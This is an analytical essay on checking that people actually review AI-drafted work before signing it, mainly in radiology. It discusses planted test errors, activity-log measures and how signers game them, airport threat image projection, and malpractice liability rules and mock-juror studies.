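Planted errors could also help by making errors less rare. If the AI's error rate is 0.2%, planting 20 errors among 1,000 drafts raises the rate the signer encounters to 2.2%. Becker and colleagues tested this idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. About half the students got 50 extra trials scattered through the task, all containing a T. The rest got 50 extra trials in a single block, half of which contained a T. The researchers gave feedback after every extra trial, and both groups found more of the rare Ts than they did without the extra trials. False alarms stayed under 2.2%. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making the target seem more common, not from the feedback.

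But the extra trials mainly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones. A radiology group that plants only wrong measurements shouldn't expect its signers to get better at noticing omissions. Reusing the AI's own past mistakes, as Yin and colleagues suggest, would help with this.

Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did no better than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes earlier experiments in which bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection but also raised false alarms. Money alone may not be enough either. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but how common a target was had a stronger effect than its reward. Airports have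 planted fake weapons in X-ray images of luggage for years, mostly to train and monitor screeners. (The next section covers how to run such tests.)

The bonus has to depend on finding a real mistake. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) asked 180 people recruited online to identify distorted photographs with an AI's help. Some earned 6p for each correct answer. Others earned 3p, plus another 3p if they chose to solve the image themselves instead of accepting the AI's suggestion. Many in the second group chose to "solve" the image and then entered the AI's answer anyway, at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% without the bonus. Their accuracy was also slightly lower, at 63.2% compared with 64.3%.

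A third group could earn an extra 6p only on images where the AI was unsure. Their accuracy rose to 65.3% overall, and from 50% to 57% on the images where people tend to beat the AI. They also finished fewer images and found the task more demanding. A hospital that paid for every edit to a draft would be copying the second group's bonus, and could expect many pointless edits.

### Rotation

Moving signers between approving drafts and reading scans without AI can't change *p* or *L*, but it might protect *q* by keeping their skills in use. How much unassisted work that takes is unclear. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which staff must handle a share *g* / (*f* × *p* + *g*) of cases themselves to keep their skill constant. In the model, *g* is how fast skill fades, *f* is how fast people learn from the AI's failures, and *p* is how often it fails. If *f* and *g* are equal,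 the share is 98% when the AI fails 2% of the time and 99.8% when it fails 0.2% of the time, which would leave a department almost no use for its AI.

The extreme answer comes from assuming that people learn only when the AI is wrong. If checking a correct draft teaches half as much as handling a failure, the share at a 2% failure rate drops to about two-thirds. The share could be much lower for experienced radiologists, and the model includes no measurements of them. The group could start with one unassisted session a week and track each signer's catch rate. It would need more signers, because reading from scratch takes longer than checking a draft.

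### What higher penalties do

The organisation can raise *L* without paying anyone, but a careful signer still misses 30% of errors and would be penalised for them. A signer who reads 167 reports a day at an error rate of 2% misses about one error a day. If each miss costs the signer $5,000, the daily penalty far exceeds the $900 earned for six hours at the group's rate of $150 an hour, so no sensible person would take the job. Even a $357 penalty would take about two-fifths of a careful signer's pay unless the group raised the hourly rate.

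Signers who can't refuse the job may discard the AI's drafts and write the reports themselves. After a careful reading that finds nothing, the chance of a remaining error is about 0.6%. Suppose the signer could avoid the penalty by discarding the draft and spending another $25 of time writing the report. Once the penalty exceeds about $4,100, it would be worth discarding every draft, even the sound ones, and the group would be paying for AI work that nobody used.

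Holstein and colleagues saw a mild version of this with bonuses instead of penalties. On images where the AI was better than people, participants accepted its suggestion 73% of the time without a bonus, 52% with the targeted bonus and 30% with the uniform one. Many who rejected the suggestion then gave the same answer themselves, so accuracy on those images didn't suffer. A radiologist who rejects a sound draft, however, loses time and may introduce a new error.

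Penalties can also make people more likely to delegate to the AI. In Huang and colleagues' model, a larger personal penalty makes people who are poor at checking the AI's work more likely to do the task by hand if they are more accurate than the AI. If the AI is more accurate, the larger penalty makes delegating more attractive to them, though it also gives them more reason to check.

Nor does a severe penalty guarantee attention. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, uses the case to argue that people who passively monitor a mostly reliable system disengage, and then absorb the blame for its design. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, conclude from an economic model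 that making the operators of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it gets them to monitor it. (A later section deals with who should bear the loss.)

A penalty for signing an unread draft would prevent much of this trouble. Careful signers could avoid that penalty completely, whereas even the closest reader could be penalised for missing an error. But the organisation would need reliable evidence of who had read what.

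## Checking whether review happened: activity logs and planted errors

Suppose a signed radiology report correctly states that there is no fluid around the lungs. The AI may have written that sentence and the radiologist signed it unread, or the AI may have reported fluid and the radiologist corrected the draft after looking at the scan. The final report is the same in both cases, so a hospital that keeps only the final text can't show whether anyone reviewed it. If a report is wrong, the hospital also can't tell whether the AI or the signer made the mistake.

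Keeping the AI's draft alongside the final version doesn't reveal every omission. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) gives the example of a note that leaves out a patient's breathlessness. If the AI left it out and the doctor didn't add it, it appears in neither the draft nor the final note, so the record should also link to the scan or recording that the AI worked from.

### What to keep for each signature

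| Item | What it can show later |
|---|---|
| The AI's original draft | What the signer changed, and who introduced an error |
| The model version | Which other outputs may have the same fault |
| What the signer opened, and for how long | Whether the signer looked at anything besides the draft |
| Each edit, with its time | Whether a correction came before signing or after a complaint |
| Rejected drafts, with reasons | Whether signers ever refuse a draft, and why |
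| Time of signing | Whether anyone acted on the work before approval |
| Number of outputs signed together | Whether the signer approved a batch in one go |

Hospitals already keep some of the logs needed to check whether review happened. Certified electronic health records in the US must log when users view, edit or print any part of a patient's record, according to Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* explains that hospitals historically used these logs to investigate security breaches. They looked for people who had opened records they shouldn't have. A check on sign-offs would look for people who signed without opening the records they should have reviewed. Medical images are often in separate software, so the hospital may have to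 combine two logs.

The AI's draft is easy to lose because the supplier may hold the only copy. Taylor and colleagues report that in the pilot at the University of California, Davis, the supplier could provide note-by-note editing figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes because of technical problems. An organisation that deploys the AI should insist on receiving its own copy of every draft.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for AI companies' own research. It would also include how much AI helped with the review and any defects that people found later, with their severity and the time it took to find them. Both are worth adding to the table, since a signer who asks a second AI to check the first one's work could leave a log that looks like careful reading.

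In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK regulator, expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. But a log of overrides alone leaves out approvals, which is where rubber-stamping happens.

### Turning clicks into minutes

An activity log records when each action happened, such as opening a note at 10:02:15 and signing it at 10:04:05. To estimate how long someone worked, researchers have to decide which gaps between entries were work and which were idle time.

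Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents*, used logs of 15.9 million actions to estimate how long 101 trainee doctors at Stanford spent using electronic health records. They counted gaps of up to five minutes between actions as time spent on the earlier action, and longer gaps as idle. About 98% of gaps fell within the limit, and the average of 5.4 hours a day changed only modestly with cut-offs of up to ten minutes.

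A five-minute cut-off is far too long for a two-minute review, though it may be fine for measuring a working day. Commercial systems use shorter cut-offs. According to Rule and colleagues, Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, stops counting after five seconds without a click or keystroke. Its competitor Cerner allows 45 seconds, and also counts any minute with enough typing, clicking or mouse movement.

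The choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose one radiologist opens a draft, scrolls after 20 seconds, reads for another 90 seconds without scrolling or clicking, and signs. A second opens a draft, takes a four-minute phone call and signs without reading or scrolling. The second draft was open longer, but only the first log shows any activity between opening and signing.

| Idle cut-off | Time credited to the reader | Time credited to the caller |
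|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0 seconds | 0 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 20 seconds | 0 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 110 seconds | 240 seconds |

Activity logs are known to miss time that people can spend reading without clicking or typing. Of the 102 studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed, 17 warned that their measures might undercount time for reasons like this, and six warned of overcounting. Only eight reported checking their measures against another source.

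Where researchers have checked logs against direct observation, the logs appear to time visits reasonably well. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observers timed 101 clinic visits, and the log's times for events such as logging in differed from theirs by a minute or less on average. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* (Rotenstein and Molina, 2024) compares a log-based estimate of 6.8 minutes per patient with 6.5 minutes from direct observation in another study. But these comparisons concern time at the computer, and a signer can sit in front of a draft without reading it. Before judging anyone's review time, the radiology group should record a few volunteers' screens and see how much of their reading its log misses.

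### What the log showed about AI-drafted replies

In the New York study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, 75 health professionals used about a fifth of the AI's drafts, according to activity logs from October 2023 to August 2024. With the drafts, replies went out 6.76% faster but took staff slightly more steps in their inboxes to send.

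The system drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of the messages never got a reply. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports the researchers' suggestion that a constant stream of often irrelevant drafts requires mental effort from staff. Drafting a reply to every message also distorts the statistics. A manager who counted each unsent draft as a rejection would conclude that staff were very strict reviewers, when in most cases nobody had replied at all. The log also can't show whether the replies staff did send were correct.

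### Four measures and how to game them

Median review time exposes the crudest rubber-stamping, such as Cigna's denials at 1.2 seconds each, but a signer who spends two minutes on 51% of reports and signs the other 49% unopened still has a median of two minutes. The share of reports signed too quickly to have been read is more useful, though signers can beat either measure by leaving a report open while they do something else.

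Comparisons of average times need care too. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency clinicians seemed to spend 22 seconds less editing each AI-assisted note, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared each of 164 clinicians' AI-assisted notes with that clinician's other notes. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, 122 physicians spent longer reading messages when they had AI drafts. They may have been checking carefully or just had more text to read.

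Speed also means little unless errors are measured too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One finds and fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, and would be rated the better worker if only time were measured.

The share of drafts a person signs unedited can identify someone who never changes anything, but a signer can game it by moving a comma. The studies of AI-drafted notes showed that it also depends on the quality of the drafts and on personal habit. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians edit for legal and workflow reasons as well as clinical ones. Counting the changed words doesn't help much, because deleting "no" from "no fracture" changes one word, while rephrasing a harmless paragraph may change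 40. The group could count changes to findings, doses and recommendations separately, so that cosmetic edits wouldn't raise those counts.

A rejection rate of zero over thousands of drafts suggests that signers either can't or don't refuse. But signers who can correct a draft rarely need to reject it, and a signer under scrutiny can reject a few harmless ones each week. The overall rate also doesn't show differences between groups. The ICO describes recruiters who carefully considered candidates with good automated scores but rubber-stamped the rejection of those marked "red". An employer would notice this only by calculating the rate separately for each type of AI recommendation.

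Agreement with a later blind review is the closest measure of what patients care about. Lijo makes a blind audit of finished work the main way to judge whether AI saves time. The auditor should see neither the AI's draft nor the signer's version. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, auditors of mental health notes scored some items differently after they began seeing an AI's recommendations.

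Errors are rare, which makes it hard to tell a careful signer from one who reads nothing by rechecking their reports. In the invented radiology group, the careful signer lets through 0.6 errors per 100 reports and the signer who reads nothing lets through 2. If an auditor who never makes mistakes rechecks 100 reports from each, the auditor has a 13% chance of finding no errors from the signer who reads nothing and a 45% chance of finding at least one from the careful signer. Signers can't prepare for a random sample drawn after they have signed, but they can fill reports with phrases such as "cannot exclude", which an auditor will struggle to mark wrong.

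Planted errors get round the shortage, because the organisation decides how many there are and knows where to look for them.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports test security screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used the scores. Managers had to check them monthly and retrain any screener who fell below a secret target. The TSA also used the scores to maintain its image library. It replaced images that nearly everyone found and checked whether frequently missed ones were unrealistically hard.

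The weak point was how the tests were run. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports sent no scores to the national database, and the TSA had no process for identifying them. It had also switched off the fake images on some new X-ray machines for long periods because the software was incompatible. GAO later marked its recommendation on reporting as implemented. An organisation that copies the idea should publish the number of planted errors alongside the score, since a month with no misses may only mean that no errors were planted.

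Secrecy was another problem in separate covert tests, where people tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Local TSA staff usually ran them, but when a contractor repeated them at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than the local results had suggested. TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding anonymous testers. The radiology group therefore has good reason to have someone outside the department choose and insert the errors.

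Planted threats can also be recognizable as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images from one European airport. After adjusting for their sampling method, they found that 24% of the images had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, and 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these faults appeared in 34%.

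Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fake threats. If they caught all the faulty images, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues also worry that screeners could learn to look for signs of fakery instead of weapons. A manager who plants a clumsy sentence in an otherwise fluent AI draft would encourage the same habit in reviewers.

### Test sets for mammogram readers

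British breast screening uses announced tests instead. Every reader must take part in the PERFORMS scheme, which provides sets of 60 mammograms twice a year, with more difficult cancers than readers normally see. *Look how far we have come* explains that such sets are needed because, with roughly 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened, an ordinary audit may take several years to show how good a reader is.

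The scores seem to reflect how well readers perform in practice. Yan Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, compared 447 readers' scores with three years of their screening results. Readers who were good at finding cancers in screening scored higher than those who were poor both at finding cancers and at clearing healthy women.

Organisers can also design a set of test cases to target one kind of mistake. In 2021, PERFORMS offered a set designed to teach readers which features don't need a recall. Yan Chen, James and colleagues (2023) reported in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* that the 317 readers who took tests both before and after this set recalled significantly fewer women afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as practice.

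A test set is a limited check because readers know they are being tested and cancers are common in the set. The Boston radiologists missed far more cancers in their daily work than in the laboratory. A radiology group could use a test set to find signers who lack the skill to catch errors, but it would need planted errors to find signers who have the skill but have stopped using it.

### What 40 out of 50 means

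Suppose a signer corrects 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%. Luck affects any score based on 50 cases. The Wilson method, a standard formula, puts the limits of the 95% range at

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share caught (0.8), *n* is the number planted (50) and *z* is 1.96. The range is about 67% to 89%.

| Caught | Score | 95% range |
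|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 400 of 500 | 80% | 76% to 83% |

If the radiology group plants 20 errors a day, each of its six signers receives 50 in 15 working days and 200 in 60. Fifty errors are enough to identify a signer who catches hardly any, but too few to rank the signers. If a signer's score drops and they catch only 35 of the next 50, that may be bad luck, though a drop to 30 would be harder to explain by chance.

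Pass marks need similar caution. If the group requires 75%, a signer who catches 80% of errors on average will fail a test with 50 planted errors nearly one time in five. With six such signers, the chance that at least one fails in any round is about 71%. Giving a second test after a low score would be fairer.

The catch rate also helps show whether a fall in corrections comes from better drafts or less careful signers. If signers correct seven real errors a day and catch 70% of the planted ones, the drafts probably contain about 7 / 0.7 = 10 real errors a day. If they catch only 35%, the drafts probably contain about 20. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

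### Choosing the errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions of something the paper should have contained. Human signers may have different weaknesses, but a test that only inserts mistakes can't show whether they also miss omissions.

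Litvak didn't count false alarms. An organisation that tests its signers has to record how often they wrongly change or reject sound drafts, because someone who objects to every draft will catch every planted error.

Planted errors should carry the same label as ordinary AI output. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they believed an AI, rather than a person, had given it.

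*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for scientific work that would also suit drafts. The tester establishes the right answer independently, saves a verified copy, and then introduces one known change. Because there is only one change, it is clear which error the reviewer was supposed to find.

An AI that helps with the review needs testing too. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafting system made a tenth as many errors as it really did. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

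### Keeping planted errors away from patients

A false sentence planted in a medical report could lead to the wrong treatment if the signer misses it, whereas an airport screener who misses a fake gun added to a scan image puts nobody in danger. It is safest to plant errors in copies of old cases under test identities, since no patient is waiting for the result. But signers may recognise these as tests if the identities or dates look odd.

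If the group alters a current patient's draft, the software must block the altered version from being released. Pressing "sign" should end the test, reveal the planted error and bring up the original draft for a proper review. Each second review takes two minutes, so 20 a day take 40 minutes, which the six signers can just about spare. The group should leave urgent cases out of the tests.

The altered draft also has to be hidden from everyone else. Emergency doctors may read preliminary reports before a radiologist signs them, and other software may copy the text. Sorin and Klang point out that later notes, referrals, billing codes and AI summaries can all reuse the contents of a signed note, so a planted error that gets into one could turn up in several places.

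Someone who doesn't sign reports should keep a list of the planted errors and confirm at the end of each shift that every one has been removed. If any are unaccounted for, the group should stop planting errors and treat the missing ones as a safety incident. The same precautions work outside medicine. An insurer can block a test denial from reaching the customer, and a software firm can plant a bug in a copy of the code that its systems block from release.

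### Surveillance, morale and lawsuits

Signers may reasonably object to an employer timing their every click. Limiting how the log is used is a better reply than pointing out that hospitals must already keep access logs, because those logs are kept to protect patients' privacy, not to rate staff. The organisation can tell signers what it records, restrict who sees individual figures, and refuse to discipline anyone on review time alone, since careful silent reading may show up in the log as inactivity.

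Tests can also make people anxious. After TSA screeners complained that parts of their annual exam caused needless anxiety and hurt their performance, the agency added practice runs and spread the exam over the year. TSA officials credited these changes with improving pass rates. Planted images may instead improve morale. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners said the fake threats made their work more engaging, and airports that used them detected more threats than airports that didn't. Screeners rarely see a real bomb, so the planted images give them feedback they would otherwise lack. Signers of good AI drafts also rarely see errors, so they too get little feedback on their reviewing.

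Doctors might still resent deception more than screeners do. The group could announce that it plants errors without revealing when, and use the first few months' results only for training. It also has to give signers enough time, because testing people who have 30 seconds per report would mostly measure the workload. The ICO expects organisations to assign reviewers a manageable caseload, and lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option to consider.

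The third objection, raised by lawyers, is that these records could be used against the signer and the hospital. In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant records from the other, a process called discovery. A log showing a ten-second review, or a test in which the signer missed 20% of planted errors, could become evidence. Keeping fewer records would avoid that, but a careful signer would then have only a signature to prove that the review took place. Investigators may be able to work out the timing from other software anyway, as they did with Reddy.

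Test scores are easier to misuse than logs, because a score of 80% sounds negligent to anyone who doesn't know how often good readers miss things. Many US states give hospitals' internal quality reviews some protection from discovery, but the rules vary and often don't cover ordinary activity logs. An organisation should therefore get legal advice on where to keep the scores before it plants any errors. It should also set how long to keep each record, because deleting logs after a dispute has begun can look like destroying evidence.

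## How courts and juries treat the person who signed

A lawsuit can reveal logs and test scores, but the patient first needs a defendant. The possible defendants are the signer, the signer's employer, the organisation that chose the AI, and the developer. A signature affects the claim against each of them differently.

### Four routes to compensation

Suppose a radiologist in the invented group signs an AI-drafted report that misses a brain bleed, and the patient suffers permanent damage. To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the radiologist owed a duty of care, that the radiologist fell below the standard of a reasonably competent radiologist, and that this failure caused the injury. In the US, a jury usually decides whether the care met that standard after hearing experts from both sides. German courts rely mainly on experts the judge appoints, according to *How Following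 Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

The signature shows who took responsibility for the report. It doesn't prove negligence, because careful radiologists miss bleeds too, but it makes the signer an obvious person to sue. In Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026), Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, says the legal risk currently falls mainly on physicians, because they sign the record and decide on the patient's care.

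A radiologist who signed without opening the scan could still win the case. The patient generally has to show that a proper review would more likely than not have prevented the injury. It probably would have if careful signers catch 70% of errors like this one. If they catch only 30%, the patient may be unable to prove that it would have, although some US states allow claims for a lost chance of a better outcome. English courts are reluctant to settle causation with statistics alone, as Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. The experts would therefore also argue about how visible this bleed was.

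Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The signature helps establish this liability by tying the mistake to a particular employee. Liability is less certain if the signer is an independent contractor, though some US courts hold a hospital liable if patients reasonably believed that the contractor worked for it. An AI system isn't an employee, as Berz points out. If the AI made the mistake and no human was negligent, the patient can't rely on vicarious liability.

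The organisation can also be negligent itself, for example by buying a system it never tested, training staff badly or giving signers too little time. A signature is a weak defence against this claim and may support it. If the radiologist signed 500 reports that day, the patient can use those signatures as evidence of an unreasonable workload.

Finally, the patient can sue the developer for selling a defective product. US law often lets the maker of a medical device meet its duty to warn patients by informing the doctor. Sara Gerke, a law professor, tells Physicians Practice that this "learned intermediary" doctrine helps keep liability on physicians. The doctrine concerns warnings, so it doesn't excuse a faulty design. But a signature also lets the developer argue that a qualified person examined the draft and chose to use it.

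David Simon, another law professor, expects many product liability claims over AI devices that reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which usually requires no clinical data. He warns that the liability risk shifts back to doctors who use a device outside the setting where it was tested. For instance, a radiologist should check that a chest X-ray tool was tested on children before using it on a child's scan.

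### The Alabama heart-screening case

In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled on a death that followed a "normal" report from heart-screening software. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that the developer wasn't held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That was one of the court's reasons for rejecting the negligence claim, but the court allowed a fraud claim against the developer to continue.

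The facts come from the ruling in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, as published by Justia. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in Albertville in August 2015 because his father had died with a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran a set of up to 31 tests under licence from HeartWise. HeartWise's staff in Texas entered the measurements into software that marked each result normal or abnormal, and no independent doctor checked the report before it went back to the clinic.

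A doctor at the clinic reviewed the report, which gave a "normal" result, and a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson. His mother testified that the nurse practitioner said yes when Sampson asked if he was healthy and could get on with his life. Sampson died 17 days later of a heart condition he had been born with. The clinic's doctor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson's death, and that he didn't believe HeartWise had ever received the images.

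Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. The trial judge ruled for all the defendants without a trial. On appeal, HeartWise pointed to a clause in the licence under which the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The Supreme Court agreed that interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists were the doctors' responsibilities.

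HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of the software's protocols. But the widow hadn't alleged a mistake in either, and had no evidence of one. On appeal she argued that the programme was badly designed, but neither her original complaint nor her experts had said so. Her cardiologist blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme meant for people in their fifties.

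The fraud claim against HeartWise survived because there was evidence that the family had relied on its website when choosing the clinic. HeartWise said in its brochure that its assessment eliminated "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors also survived, because those defendants had never asked the trial judge to dismiss them. The court sent these claims back to the trial court, so it didn't decide who, if anyone, was to blame for the death.

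A clause that leaves the final decision to doctors can therefore protect a developer from a claim that it misdiagnosed someone. The clause may not help if the developer entered the wrong data, wrote faulty rules or exaggerated what its product could do. The ruling is a weak guide to modern AI because HeartWise's software compared measurements with set protocols, whereas a language model may draft the whole diagnosis.

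Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Gerke thinks liability in medicine still falls mainly on physicians and hospitals. Both could be right, since Hilbert was describing AI in general. The American Medical Association evidently shares Gerke's concern, because in November 2026 it called for laws to protect doctors (see the next section).

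### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has made developers easier to sue. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* dates the EU's product liability rules to 1985. Under these rules, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Directive 2024/2853 extends these rules to software, including AI. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

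The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. They can also presume one if the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

The most important provision for sign-offs is that a developer's liability to the patient doesn't shrink because someone else's error contributed to the harm. If a defective AI draft misses a bleed and a radiologist carelessly signs it, the patient can claim the full amount from the developer, which may then try to recover some of it from the radiologist or hospital. The developer can still argue that the draft wasn't defective, because its instructions told users to have every draft reviewed. A court would then have to decide how accurate people are entitled to expect a system to be when its instructions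 require review.

According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a developer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, for as long as it controls the software. This gives hospitals another reason to record which version of the AI drafted each report.

The directive covers injuries to people but not purely financial losses. A patient injured by a wrong prescription could use the new rules, but someone who only lost money when an insurer wrongly rejected a claim could not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear any losses caused by its AI agent. ActuIA adds that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries, so a firm that rebrands another developer's system takes on this risk.

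Some countries won't be ready by the deadline. According to Januschewsky, Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament five days before it, although consultation on a draft had closed on 12 November. A directive binds governments, so until a country passes its own law, a patient generally can't rely on the directive alone to sue a private company. Anyone writing a contract or sign-off rule should check the law in each country where the AI will be used. Britain is outside the EU and has its own product liability law.

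The directive doesn't change the national rules on a doctor's negligence. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, but in early 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The proposal would have helped people who had to prove that someone was at fault, by giving them better access to evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output.

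The withdrawal probably matters less for signed work than for AI that acts alone. Berz notes that the proposal treated ordinary negligence claims as adequate when a clinician acts on AI advice. Berz disagrees because doctors may be unable to examine how the AI reached its advice. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers were still split in October.

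### How mock jurors judge a missed diagnosis

Most malpractice cases settle out of court or take years to reach a verdict, so researchers test how jurors might react by giving people short invented cases (vignettes). Michael Bernstein and colleagues published one such experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults whether a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer had met the duty of care. Xi and Shroff (2025) summarise the results in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*. The table shows the share who answered "no", which counted as siding against the radiologist.

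| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 64–65% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row, but participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had found the problem. When the AI had missed it too, its agreement didn't clearly help the radiologist, since the difference from the cases without AI could be due to chance.

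Participants became more lenient when they learned the AI's error rate. They were also less harsh on a radiologist who had overruled the AI if they knew that half of its alarms were false. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people treat AI as magic until someone tells them it makes mistakes. That explanation fits the false-alarm result well. But participants could also infer from an error rate of 1% that the AI's all-clears are very reliable, so some may have thought it reasonable to agree with one. In either case, a hospital would have to measure its system's error rate before it could offer the figure in court.

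### Reading the scan before and after the AI

A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the order of work matters. Its 282 participants read about a patient with stroke symptoms whose brain scan an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI's result, then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

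According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist did a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist did two. Given the group sizes, the true gap could plausibly be from about 11 to 33 percentage points. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the level of blame after two readings was close to the level when the radiologist had no AI.

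The experiment can't show why the second version drew less blame. Jurors may value an opinion that the radiologist formed before seeing the AI's, or they may just give credit for looking twice. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result, would have helped separate these explanations. It's also unknown whether two readings would reduce blame if the AI had also missed the bleed.

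The experiment also didn't cover a radiologist who spots the bleed alone and then changes the answer because the AI disagrees. If the software saves the first answer, as an independent check requires, the patient's lawyer could show the jury that the radiologist was right at first. That may be fair to the patient, but a hospital shouldn't adopt two readings assuming that the record will always help its staff.

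### When the AI recommends a treatment

Jurors may judge a doctor's decision about AI treatment advice differently from a missed finding. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and harmed the patient. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer for whom the AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

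| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups rated doctors lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, ratings were similar whether or not the doctor followed it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI.

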